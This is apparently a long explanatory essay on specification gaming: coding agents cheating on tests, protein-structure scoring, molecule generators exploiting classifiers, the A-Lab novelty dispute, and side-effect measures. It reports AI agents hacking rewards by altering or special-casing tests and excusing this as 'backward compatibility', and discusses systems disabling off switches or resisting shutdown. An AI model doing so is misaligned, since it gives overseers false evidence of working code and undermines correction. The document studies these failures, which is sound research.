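Clearer instructions reduced cheating in some experiments but not in others. METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt of a task on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, and the rate stayed at 80%. When METR asked for methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%, though with only 20 runs per prompt the difference may be due to chance. On short conflicting tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under their loosest prompt, which was to implement the specification and pass all the tests. When they told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench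 tasks, a similar change reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

The strict prompt may have worked better than METR's because it gave the model something to do instead of cheating. Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports this explanation. When models could end a SWE-bench run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This remedy openly reintroduces human judgement, since someone has to deal with the flagged tasks.

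A second model can judge whether an agent cheated. Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent wrote code to satisfy an altered test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the excuse. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent meant to mislead or had misunderstood the task. Either way, the score depended on a plausible explanation, and automatic tests were supposed to prevent that.

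Models are also unreliable at repairing tests. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong fixes he had found, and 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. He then used a judge model to assess which tests blocked the wrong fixes. Of the 61 positive verdicts he could check by running the code, 30 were wrong. He recommends running the code wherever that can settle the question.

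Developers could penalize a model in training when a judge flags cheating, but METR warns that this would also reward cheating that the judge misses. It cites OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in cleverer ways. METR thinks using the judge to find loopholes and then fixing the scorer may be more robust, though harder.

A related safeguard is to keep a better scorer out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a scorer with known loopholes supplied the reward and a strict one only audited the results. Like the transit planners' held-back criteria, the strict scorer provides an independent audit only until it is used in training.

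Manual repair is slow and incomplete. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. His attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Taking people out of the scorer

When a program scores the work, confident explanations and tidy comments don't raise the score. Anyone can rerun the tests, and outsiders can find errors the developers missed, as happened with Sakana's kernels. Once someone fixes a loophole, it stays closed for every later run. These are advantages over a human judge, whose blind spots are harder to find and can't be fixed.

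However, an automatic scorer doesn't prevent reward hacking, and neither would removing human models from the system being scored. Zhong and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm that had no knowledge of people had to bring a simulated aircraft to a stop. It got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero. A system without human models would be less able to invent an excuse that convinces a reviewer, but it could still find loopholes like this one.

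An AI that doesn't model humans would also lose a safeguard, because an instruction such as "stop if the tests contradict the task" works only if the system can tell what the task's author meant. GPT-5 can often do this, and on some tasks the instruction nearly eliminated its cheating. Without that understanding, people would have to put everything they want into the tests, and the SWE-bench audits show that experienced engineers often fail to do this.

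## Predicting proteins and designing molecules

The SWE-bench tests went wrong because people had to write them. Some scientific tasks don't need a person to write the answer. The positions of a protein's atoms don't depend on what anyone expects, and an experiment can measure them. Other tasks involve far more candidates than laboratories can test, so researchers score them with a formula or a learned predictor instead. Either way, the AI system has a number to improve, but a predictor's score can be wrong in ways that an optimiser can exploit.

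### AlphaFold's task

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Experiments to find the shape are slow, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, describes two earlier approaches. One simulated the physical forces, which took too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins. The other used evolutionary history. For example, two positions in the chain that tend to change together across related proteins probably touch in the folded shape.

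AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that uses such evolutionary evidence. According to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* (2025), it learned from the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and predicts the coordinates of a protein's heavier atoms. The specification is to match the coordinates an experiment would find as closely as possible.

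A community test called CASP has measured the accuracy of protein structure predictions since 1994. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that every two years, the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still solving or have just solved but not released. Research groups have three weeks to return predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results.

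The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines using the alpha carbons, one central atom in each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental positions, and the other terms use cutoffs of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 60% of its alpha carbons within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 82 out of 100.

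People chose this formula, and another one could rank predictions differently. Suppose a prediction places 90% of the alpha carbons within half an ångström but misplaces the other 10%, a loose tail, by 20 ångströms. It scores 90. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so the tail dominates and the result is a poor 6.3 ångströms.

*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 came first at CASP14 in 2020 with a total of 244.0, against 92.1 for the second group. These totals appear to be sums of z-scores, which measure how far a group's GDT_TS was above or below the average for each target. The totals show that AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of its competitors, but they don't measure how close its predictions were to the experimental structures.

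This specification leaves little to exploit. The program with the stored leap years passed because it contained the test answers, but at CASP the answers aren't public, and a group's submission can't change the experiment. A group can legitimately use the known structure of a related protein, and CASP has a separate category for proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. CASP's targets are also harder on average than a random structure from the archive.

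This task involves very little knowledge of humans. Biologists decided which proteins were worth studying, so the archive reflects their interests, but it contains almost nothing that would help a system mislead them. The result was also very useful. The AlphaFold database offers predicted structures for almost every known protein, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is probably the best example for people who propose building AI for science alone.

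### What one set of coordinates leaves out

Many proteins change shape as they work. A protein that opens to admit a smaller molecule and then closes around it has at least two correct structures. If the experiment recorded the closed form, a good prediction of the open form would score badly, and even a perfect score wouldn't show how the protein moves between the two. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* presents the program as a complement to nuclear magnetic resonance, an experimental method that can also show how proteins move.

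GDT_TS also does not measure side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often determine whether a drug will bind. CASP's assessors use other measures for finer details such as hydrogen bonds.

AlphaFold relies on known structures and related sequences, so it has less information to use when a protein is unlike anything in its training data. It also estimates the accuracy of each part of its predicted structure, which helps users decide which parts to rely on. Users most need these estimates for unusual proteins, but the estimates are themselves predictions and may be least reliable in those cases.

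### When a predictor replaces the experiment

Drug designers have no test results for molecules that nobody has made. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes a common way of searching for such molecules by computer. Researchers collect molecules that laboratories have tested against a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and train a classifier to predict from a molecule's structure whether it is active against that target. A second program, the generator, proposes new molecules, and the classifier scores them. The generator then produces more molecules like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats many times without any experiments.

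In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested how reliable such scores are. They used data on three human proteins that drug developers target: JAK2, EGFR and DRD2. For each protein, they split the tested molecules into two halves and trained three random forest classifiers. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active, and the score was the share of trees that voted yes. The first classifier, trained on one half, guided the generator. The second used the same half but a different random seed, and the third used the other half. Langevin and colleagues note that practitioners usually treat such classifiers as interchangeable.

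The two extra classifiers provided an independent check on the molecules. With all three generators that Renz and colleagues tried, the guiding score rose well above the scores from these classifiers. The score from the classifier trained on the other half of the data sometimes fell while the guiding score was still rising. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, adds that the high-scoring molecules often contained unstable groups or long chains that chemists could not feasibly make.

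Renz and colleagues also examined a simpler benchmark that only requires a generator to produce new molecules resembling known ones. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol. The researchers' "AddCarbon" model picked a known molecule and inserted a C at a random place, which could turn ethanol into propanol, CCCO. All its molecules counted as valid, and all counted as novel because the novelty check ruled out only exact copies. The model designed nothing that a chemist would want, yet it scored 0.871 on a measure of resemblance to real molecules, close to the 0.913 of a trained neural network.

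Langevin and colleagues reproduced the experiment with the three classifiers but disputed Renz and colleagues' conclusion that the generators exploited quirks of the guiding classifier. That conclusion assumes that the classifiers agreed before any optimisation, so Langevin and colleagues compared their scores on molecules held out from training and on close variants of those molecules. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half of the data. A generator that did not exploit any quirks would therefore show a similar gap. The EGFR set also had only 40 active molecules, about 20 for each half. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, the gap did not appear.

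They acknowledge that generators may still exploit quirks. Under both explanations, a high score is weak evidence of activity for a chemist deciding which molecules to make. Even when a generator exploits no quirks, choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours molecules that the classifier has overrated by chance, which is a mild form of Goodhart's law.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the search once the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues object that this withholds much of the data from the guiding classifier, and a small project may not have enough to spare. Their results suggest checking first that the classifiers agree on ordinary molecules.

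### Synthesis scores and laboratory feedback

Activity is only one requirement, and researchers have added scores for others, such as how easily chemists could make a molecule, but these scores also have gaps. *Modular Framework for 3D Molecular Generation in Computational Chemistry Applications* (2026) reports that its generator produced molecules with boron atoms that water could attack and ring systems that would be hard to synthesise. Two standard synthesis scores did not penalise these faults. Guiding a generator with one of the scores improved its average on that score, but this doesn't show that chemists could make the molecules, because the score misses some important faults.

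*Revisiting Target‐Aware de novo Molecular Generation with TarPass* (2026) compared molecules from many generators with a set of reference compounds. On QED, a formula for how much a molecule resembles a drug, the reference compounds averaged 0.474, while most generators that didn't work in three dimensions scored above 0.6. Their molecules are unlikely to be better drugs than the reference compounds, so the formula is probably easy to satisfy. For most generators that build a molecule directly inside the protein's binding site, the molecules triggered about 50% more warnings for undesirable chemical groups than the reference compounds.

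Optimising for ease of synthesis improved one generator's synthesis score by 0.9, on a scale where the reference compounds averaged about 3. But that generator was one of only two, both optimised, that didn't match real compounds on Lipinski's rule of five, an older rule of thumb for drug-likeness. These rules and warning lists summarise chemists' experience, so each repair adds some human knowledge to the specification.

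Past data can't fully establish whether a molecule generator is good. Handa and Bender concluded that judging one retrospectively appears "difficult or even impossible". If a generator proposes a molecule that nobody has made, there is no record of whether it works.

A more reliable remedy is to make some of the molecules, test them and retrain the predictor on the results. If the molecules scored well only because of a flaw in the predictor, the new measurements should expose it. But each round takes laboratory time and corrects only the predictions that the experiment tests. Testing whether a molecule binds to EGFR in a dish won't show whether it damages the liver. Somebody also has to interpret the measurements correctly, which proved difficult for a laboratory that ran largely without people.

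### Whether A-Lab made new compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. The researchers chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that were missing from a large database of known crystals. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and a temperature, and robots mixed and heated the ingredients.

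The laboratory then directed X-rays at the product. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared the product's pattern with the one expected from the target. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, the software could use the result to choose a different recipe. This feedback improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

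The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined these and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

Much of the dispute concerns how the atoms are arranged. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a disordered crystal, in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random. If the two metals followed a fixed pattern, the crystal would be ordered and could count as a different compound. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate. Many of the supposedly new compounds were ordered versions of known disordered ones.

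One target was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with magnesium and nickel in a fixed order. That order would have produced extra X-ray peaks, which the measured pattern lacked. Leeman and colleagues also worked out the composition from the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide. In the structure that A-Lab's researchers reported, it was 4.20311. If the width changes in proportion to the mixture, nickel's share of the metal atoms is

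(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

In the formula Mg₃NiO₄, nickel's share of the metal atoms is 0.25. The laboratory had apparently made the right mixture, but as a disordered crystal of a type chemists had studied for years.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in 35 of the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes. In 24, they found no evidence of the predicted order, and in 18 the computed pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. In eight, the original researchers had tested the pattern against a different structure from the one predicted, so the specification had changed to suit the result. Three compounds were already in the database of known crystals. Five samples were related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

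A-Lab tested whether the target could fit the X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that to claim a material is new, one must also show that it fits the pattern better than known compounds or mixtures of them. X-rays alone can't always show this. Tin and antimony atoms, for example, differ by only one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically, so a pattern may look the same whether or not the atoms are arranged in order.

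Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", meaning a better fit to the X-ray data. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and classed four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. In the corrected paper, they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success and no longer use "novel" in the title.

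Under that definition, missing evidence of order is no longer an error, which answers the most common objection. It is less certain that every sample contained its target. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Reviewers assessed this new analysis, which counts in its favour. But the remaining claim, that robots made compounds new to their software, is much weaker than the original, because chemists already knew many of these compounds or close relatives of them.

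The same mistake has happened since. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its tool for predicting new materials. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was a known disordered compound from the tool's training data.

A-Lab also relied heavily on people's earlier work. Its software was trained on more than 24,000 publications, and recipes based on them produced 30 of the 36 successes. The researchers excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements from the targets, a choice that kept the task safe and affordable but did not follow from the physics of crystals.

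### From a molecule to a medicine

Langevin and colleagues note that a drug candidate must be active against its target and also meet several criteria for safety and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it). They doubt that a single score can always capture all these requirements. Predicting toxicity well also requires information about human bodies. If a bug flipped the sign of a penalty on toxicity, the generator would search for poisons, the kind of failure Kumar and Garrabrant feared from objectives close to what people value.

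Even if a system predicted every chemical and biological effect correctly, somebody would still have to choose which disease to treat. Drug developers are interested in EGFR because of its role in some cancers, and in DRD2 because many antipsychotic drugs act on it. The structures of these proteins don't show whether a rare fatal illness should take priority over a common mild one.

The dose raises a similar question. A low dose of a drug might help 5,000 of 10,000 patients and seriously harm one, while a higher dose helps 6,000 and seriously harms ten. Many patients would accept the extra risk for the extra chance of benefit if they had a deadly cancer, but not if they had a headache. Developers would normally get such numbers from trials on people, and for pain or depression the main measurement is often what patients say about how they feel. The results also depend on how patients behave,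 since a drug that works when people take it three times a day may fail if they keep forgetting the afternoon dose.

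## Two strawberries on a plate: a physical goal and nothing else

A medicine has to suit patients, so its specification ends up referring to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has proposed a task that seems to involve no people. In MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he asks for an AI that can make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate "without destroying the whole damned universe".

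Yudkowsky chose the task because it is technically hard but raises no deep moral question. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, but the task is clearly physically possible. He still thinks it contains 90% of the difficulty of alignment, if not 99%. A very capable system might find it convenient to stop anyone from switching it off, put fortresses around the strawberries, and build other superintelligences to help. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a fortress that raises the chance of success from 0.990 to 0.991 is worth building, even if building it destroys whatever was on the site.

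Nate Soares, also of MIRI, adds that the AI must do nothing else afterwards. According to his *A central AI alignment problem*, copying the cells would require great ability, and making a strawberry instead of something else would show that people can direct that ability. Stopping would show either that the system is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, or that it matches "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". The second possibility is awkward for anyone who wants a task defined independently of humans, because "nothing" would then be a human idea.

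The AI can't avoid all side effects, because making a strawberry uses up sugar and warms the air. One defender of the task suggests giving the AI a room full of supplies, or a football stadium if necessary, and asking it not to steer the large-scale state of the world outside. People then have to decide what counts as large-scale.

The specification therefore has to name a physical goal and exclude nearly everything else. Taylor et al. (2016) list both among their open research questions. They ask how a system could pursue goals about its environment instead of its sensory data, and what would make it do so with minimal side effects (changes that the specification neither requires nor forbids).

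### Carbon bound to four carbons

The problem of naming a goal is easier to see with diamond than with strawberries, which are more complicated. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes a hypothetical AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. This definition doesn't mention people, and the article uses it to set aside the difficulty of conveying complex human values. The AI also has practically unlimited computing power, so speed is not an obstacle.

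The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the AI's world model, its internal description of how the environment behaves.

Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its sensory input. If the agent has a webcam, the programmers can interpret a program's prediction of the webcam's signal, but not what happens inside the program. A successful program may well contain a model of every atom in the room, yet no general rule locates the diamonds in that model. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help, because the agent could take control of the webcam and feed pictures to it, much as the robot hand fooled its evaluator by hovering in front of the object.

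The programmers could instead restrict the agent to models whose layout they know. In Arbital's example, the programmers understand atoms but have never heard of atomic nuclei. Their AI's model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. It does this for every future it considers, weights the counts by probability, and takes the action with the highest expected count, and a program can check each of these steps.

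Then the agent runs experiments that reveal nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would keep counting carbon atoms. The agent can't draw that conclusion because its models contain only indivisible atoms. The simplest explanation it can express is that a giant computer, built of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. Because the agent in effect values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon, which don't exist, it then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

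In requirements engineering terms, the domain assumption W was false, as it was when faster trains reached the level crossing. The crossing's rule still made sense with faster trains, but here W also supplied the specification's vocabulary, so once W fails, "type 6" no longer refers to anything.

This can happen even if the agent's physical theory stays the same. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, instead of tracking every atom. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered a new physical theory, and the old counting rule might fail then too.

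### Carrying a goal into a new world model

Peter de Blanc described the general problem in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011). An ontology here is the set of states or objects that an agent's model uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal is a score over those states, replacing the model may leave the goal undefined. In that case, the agent can't plan until the goal has a definition in the new model.

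De Blanc worked with small models, each made up of a finite list of states and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. His method looks for a translation between the old states and the new ones under which the two models behave as similarly as possible. When a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, it gets a mixture of their scores.

For example, an agent may believe that a corridor has three positions, and give the right-hand end a score of 1 and the others 0. It then learns that there are six positions. Walking right has no effect at the right-hand end in either model, so a good translation matches the old right-hand end to the new one, and the sixth position gets a score of 1. If the fifth position corresponds 40% to the old right-hand end and 60% to the old middle, it gets a score of 0.4.

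This procedure is attractive here because it needs no information about people, but it doesn't determine whether whoever set the goal would have wanted the fifth position to count. Arbital gives a similar case. An agent that has learned about neutrons can see that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Its old model did not distinguish the two, so that model doesn't settle whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14. A physicist might say yes, while someone buying a ring might object to the radioactivity. Redrawing a category can therefore settle a question of value. Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once we know which parts of a human mind they share.

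Most reasonable answers would still produce a lot of diamond, so the choice between them seems to matter little. The danger is that a strong optimiser will look for whichever borderline material is easiest to make. One remedy is a conservative concept, which covers typical examples and excludes strange ones. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of drawing a simple boundary around sample burritos that lets in as few other things as possible. The same approach might keep plastic or poisonous strawberries off the plate. People would choose the samples, but a system would learn very little about human psychology from a tray of ordinary strawberries.

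The agent could also ask its programmers about borderline cases, but "programmer" is another term in its world model, so it might lose track of them as it lost track of carbon. A commenter on Arbital's article replied that an agent able to learn from perception what a programmer is could do so again under a new physical theory. The commenter attributed the difficulty to a toy example so simple that people are tempted to write the definition by hand.

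That reply fits current AI systems fairly well, since they learn most of their concepts from data. The commenter still granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. And if the data are human descriptions of diamonds, the training still depends on people even though the definition no longer mentions them.

### Whether different learners find the same categories

The hope described on Arbital is that a good world model would already contain diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844 on its list. The programmers could find this category without knowing its number, by searching for things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement or by tracing the causes of pictures of diamonds. The program would repeat the search after each change to the model.

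The researcher John Wentworth has developed a broader version of this hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a few summaries usually contain most of the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its pressure and temperature predict most of its effect on its surroundings. Different learners in the same world should then find many of the same summaries. If so, some concepts depend more on the world than on people, which would partly answer the earlier worry that every useful concept is implicitly human.

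*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) provides some evidence for this. The researchers compared neural networks trained on images with networks trained on text, testing whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Agreement increased as the language models improved. However, the best score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or simply poor agreement. Part of the similarity could also come from shared human interests, since people took the photographs and wrote the text.

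Learners can also share categories that people lack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a classifier assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The changes evidently contained patterns that predict what is in a picture, although people don't notice them.

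Crystal structures, and probably cells, seem to be among the categories any learner is most likely to find. "Plate" may be the word in the strawberry task that depends most on people, since they make plates to eat from, but a system that knew nothing about meals could still recognise a particular disc of fired clay from its measurements. Specifying the goal may therefore require only a little human information, provided the task stays this simple.

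### Measuring what else changes

The designers could try to exclude everything else by listing the harms the AI must avoid, but they would certainly miss some. *Low impact*, a reference article on AI side effects, describes another approach, in which the AI avoids all large side effects. "Large" may have a simpler core than "bad", which depends on everything people value. A general penalty on large side effects could also cover things that the AI becomes able to affect only later, which nobody would have thought to list.

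A formula that supplies such a penalty is an impact measure. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in 2018 called relative reachability, which counts the situations that the agent could have brought about but no longer can. With s as the current state, b as a baseline state for comparison, and S as the set of all possible states, the penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over every state x in S

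R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's total score is its ordinary reward minus β·d(s, b), where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a room has four possible states: a vase is whole or broken, and a strawberry is on or off a plate. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5 before weighting. Putting the strawberry on the plate adds no penalty, since the agent can take it off again.

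Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing. The comparison uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that the agent isn't actually pursuing. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* explains the reasoning behind this. The reward function that people truly want is very hard to write down, but it correlates with many others. An agent that preserves its ability to serve those others has probably preserved its ability to serve the true one. In a simplified form, with n auxiliary rewards, the score for action a in state s is

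R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and pursues that reward from then on. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a short route to the plate earns 1 but shifts the other attainable values by 0.5 on average, because it goes through a flower bed. A longer route earns 0.9 and shifts them by 0.1.

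| Penalty weight λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | −4 | −0.1 | 0 |

The long route wins once λ exceeds 0.25. Above 9 both routes score below zero, so the agent stays where it is.

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. This difference matters for Yudkowsky's fortresses, because an agent that takes over a city to protect its strawberries gains many abilities. The auxiliary rewards can be random, so nobody has to tell the agent what people value.

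### Experiments in small worlds

Both groups first tested their measures in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves from square to square. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a longer path leaves the box movable. An agent that maximises only the task reward takes the shortest path. With a suitable penalty weight, either measure makes the agent take the longer one.

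In another of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent can disable its off switch. A penalty only on lost abilities gives the agent no reason to leave the switch working, since staying on only increases what it can do. Their two-sided penalty also applies to gains, and it deterred the agent from disabling the switch.

In these gridworlds a program can compute attainable values exactly. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in 2019, is much larger. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide whether each cell on a board lives or dies, and a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and the benchmark separately measures damage to other patterns that don't count toward the agent's reward.

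In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with one auxiliary reward, which they obtained by training a network to compress images of the board into a single number. The agents completed their tasks with many fewer side effects than ordinary agents, with modest training overhead. This is encouraging because the researchers had not deliberately connected that number to the patterns that the benchmark protected.

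Later work has tested side effects in settings closer to ordinary use. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan and colleagues gave language-model agents incomplete instructions and simulated tools, such as an email account or a bank. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to an automatic evaluator. The agents are now old, and human reviewers considered only 68.8% of the identified failures realistic. The evaluator was a language model that judged what would count as harm, so unlike the SafeLife score, it depended on a model of humans.

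Soares doubts that success in small worlds is much evidence about how powerful systems will behave. He imagines a developer who trains an AI not to strip-mine the landscape in the game *Minecraft*, finds that this works, and concludes that low impact is easy. Soares expects the AI's abilities to carry over to new domains but such restraints to fail. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, but nothing comparable pulls an AI towards its developers' goals. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but did not stop them from inventing condoms.

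He says he is largely stating this view rather than arguing for it, but it bears on the SafeLife result. The formula was part of the agent's training reward, and training produced a network that had learned to act cautiously on boards of that kind. The network need not contain anything like the formula, so its caution might not carry over to a very different world.

### Compared with what

Every impact measure needs a baseline. An obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started, but people also change the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt.

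The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the diner alone, but it has a reason to undo its own work. In another gridworld, a vase on a moving belt will break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. Once it has the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. *Low impact* gives a worse example, an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to its previous level.

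Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, leaving it alone keeps it safe, so putting it back incurs a penalty. However, this can also remove the incentive to undo damage. If an agent opens a door and the wind starts to blow a vase over, closing the door incurs a penalty because it changes what would happen if the agent did nothing, even though everybody would want it closed.

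The comparison with inaction can also fail when there are two agents, each of which would finish the job if the other stopped. Each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, even though together they may have an enormous effect. *Low impact* credits Stuart Armstrong, who did early work on such measures, with noticing this problem. A single agent could create the same situation by building a backup of itself.

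Doing nothing isn't always harmless. If a program controlling a nuclear plant stops acting, the reactor may overheat, and if a program driving a car stops acting, the car is left unsteered. Someone has to choose a safe default, which requires knowing what people are trying to protect. The strawberry task avoids this problem fairly well, because the AI can start in a room where nothing depends on it.

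### Which changes count

The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the world. Suppose a room contains twenty things that the agent could permanently damage, a vase and nineteen floor tiles. Each is either intact or damaged, so the room has 2²⁰ possible states. Breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, and so does scratching one tile. If the number of steps doesn't matter, both actions therefore get the same relative reachability penalty of 0.5.

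The total penalty can also reach its ceiling. After the agent has scratched ten tiles, it can reach only 1 state in 1,024. Breaking the vase then adds less than 0.0005 to the penalty, because the agent has already lost access to nearly every state. *Low impact* describes the same failure on the scale of the universe. Every action slightly affects everything in its future, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small effects soon become large. If the measure counts all these effects, every action gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which action the AI chooses. This could happen suddenly, when an AI that had seemed cautious acquires a more detailed world model.

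Designers could give the vase more weight than a tile, but that weight comes from what people care about. They could also count only changes the agent could foresee, though this might permit an AI to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

In response to Kumar and Garrabrant in 2019, Armstrong made the general argument that most of the approaches they had listed as free of human models, including impact measures, require at least a partial specification of human preferences, and so at least partial modelling of humans. In the room, no physical fact makes a broken vase worse than a scratched tile, and the order would be reversed if the vase were rubbish and the tiles a Roman mosaic. But Armstrong also thought partial preferences could be enough. A designer might need to know which objects in a room matter, but not need a theory of everything people value.

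Using random auxiliary rewards instead of choosing weights still requires a choice of how to describe the world, because the rewards have to be random over some description. If the description includes every tile and omits the vase, random rewards will protect the tiles rather than the vase. The compressed number in SafeLife came from images of a board on which each cell was already distinct, and somebody had decided what those images would show.

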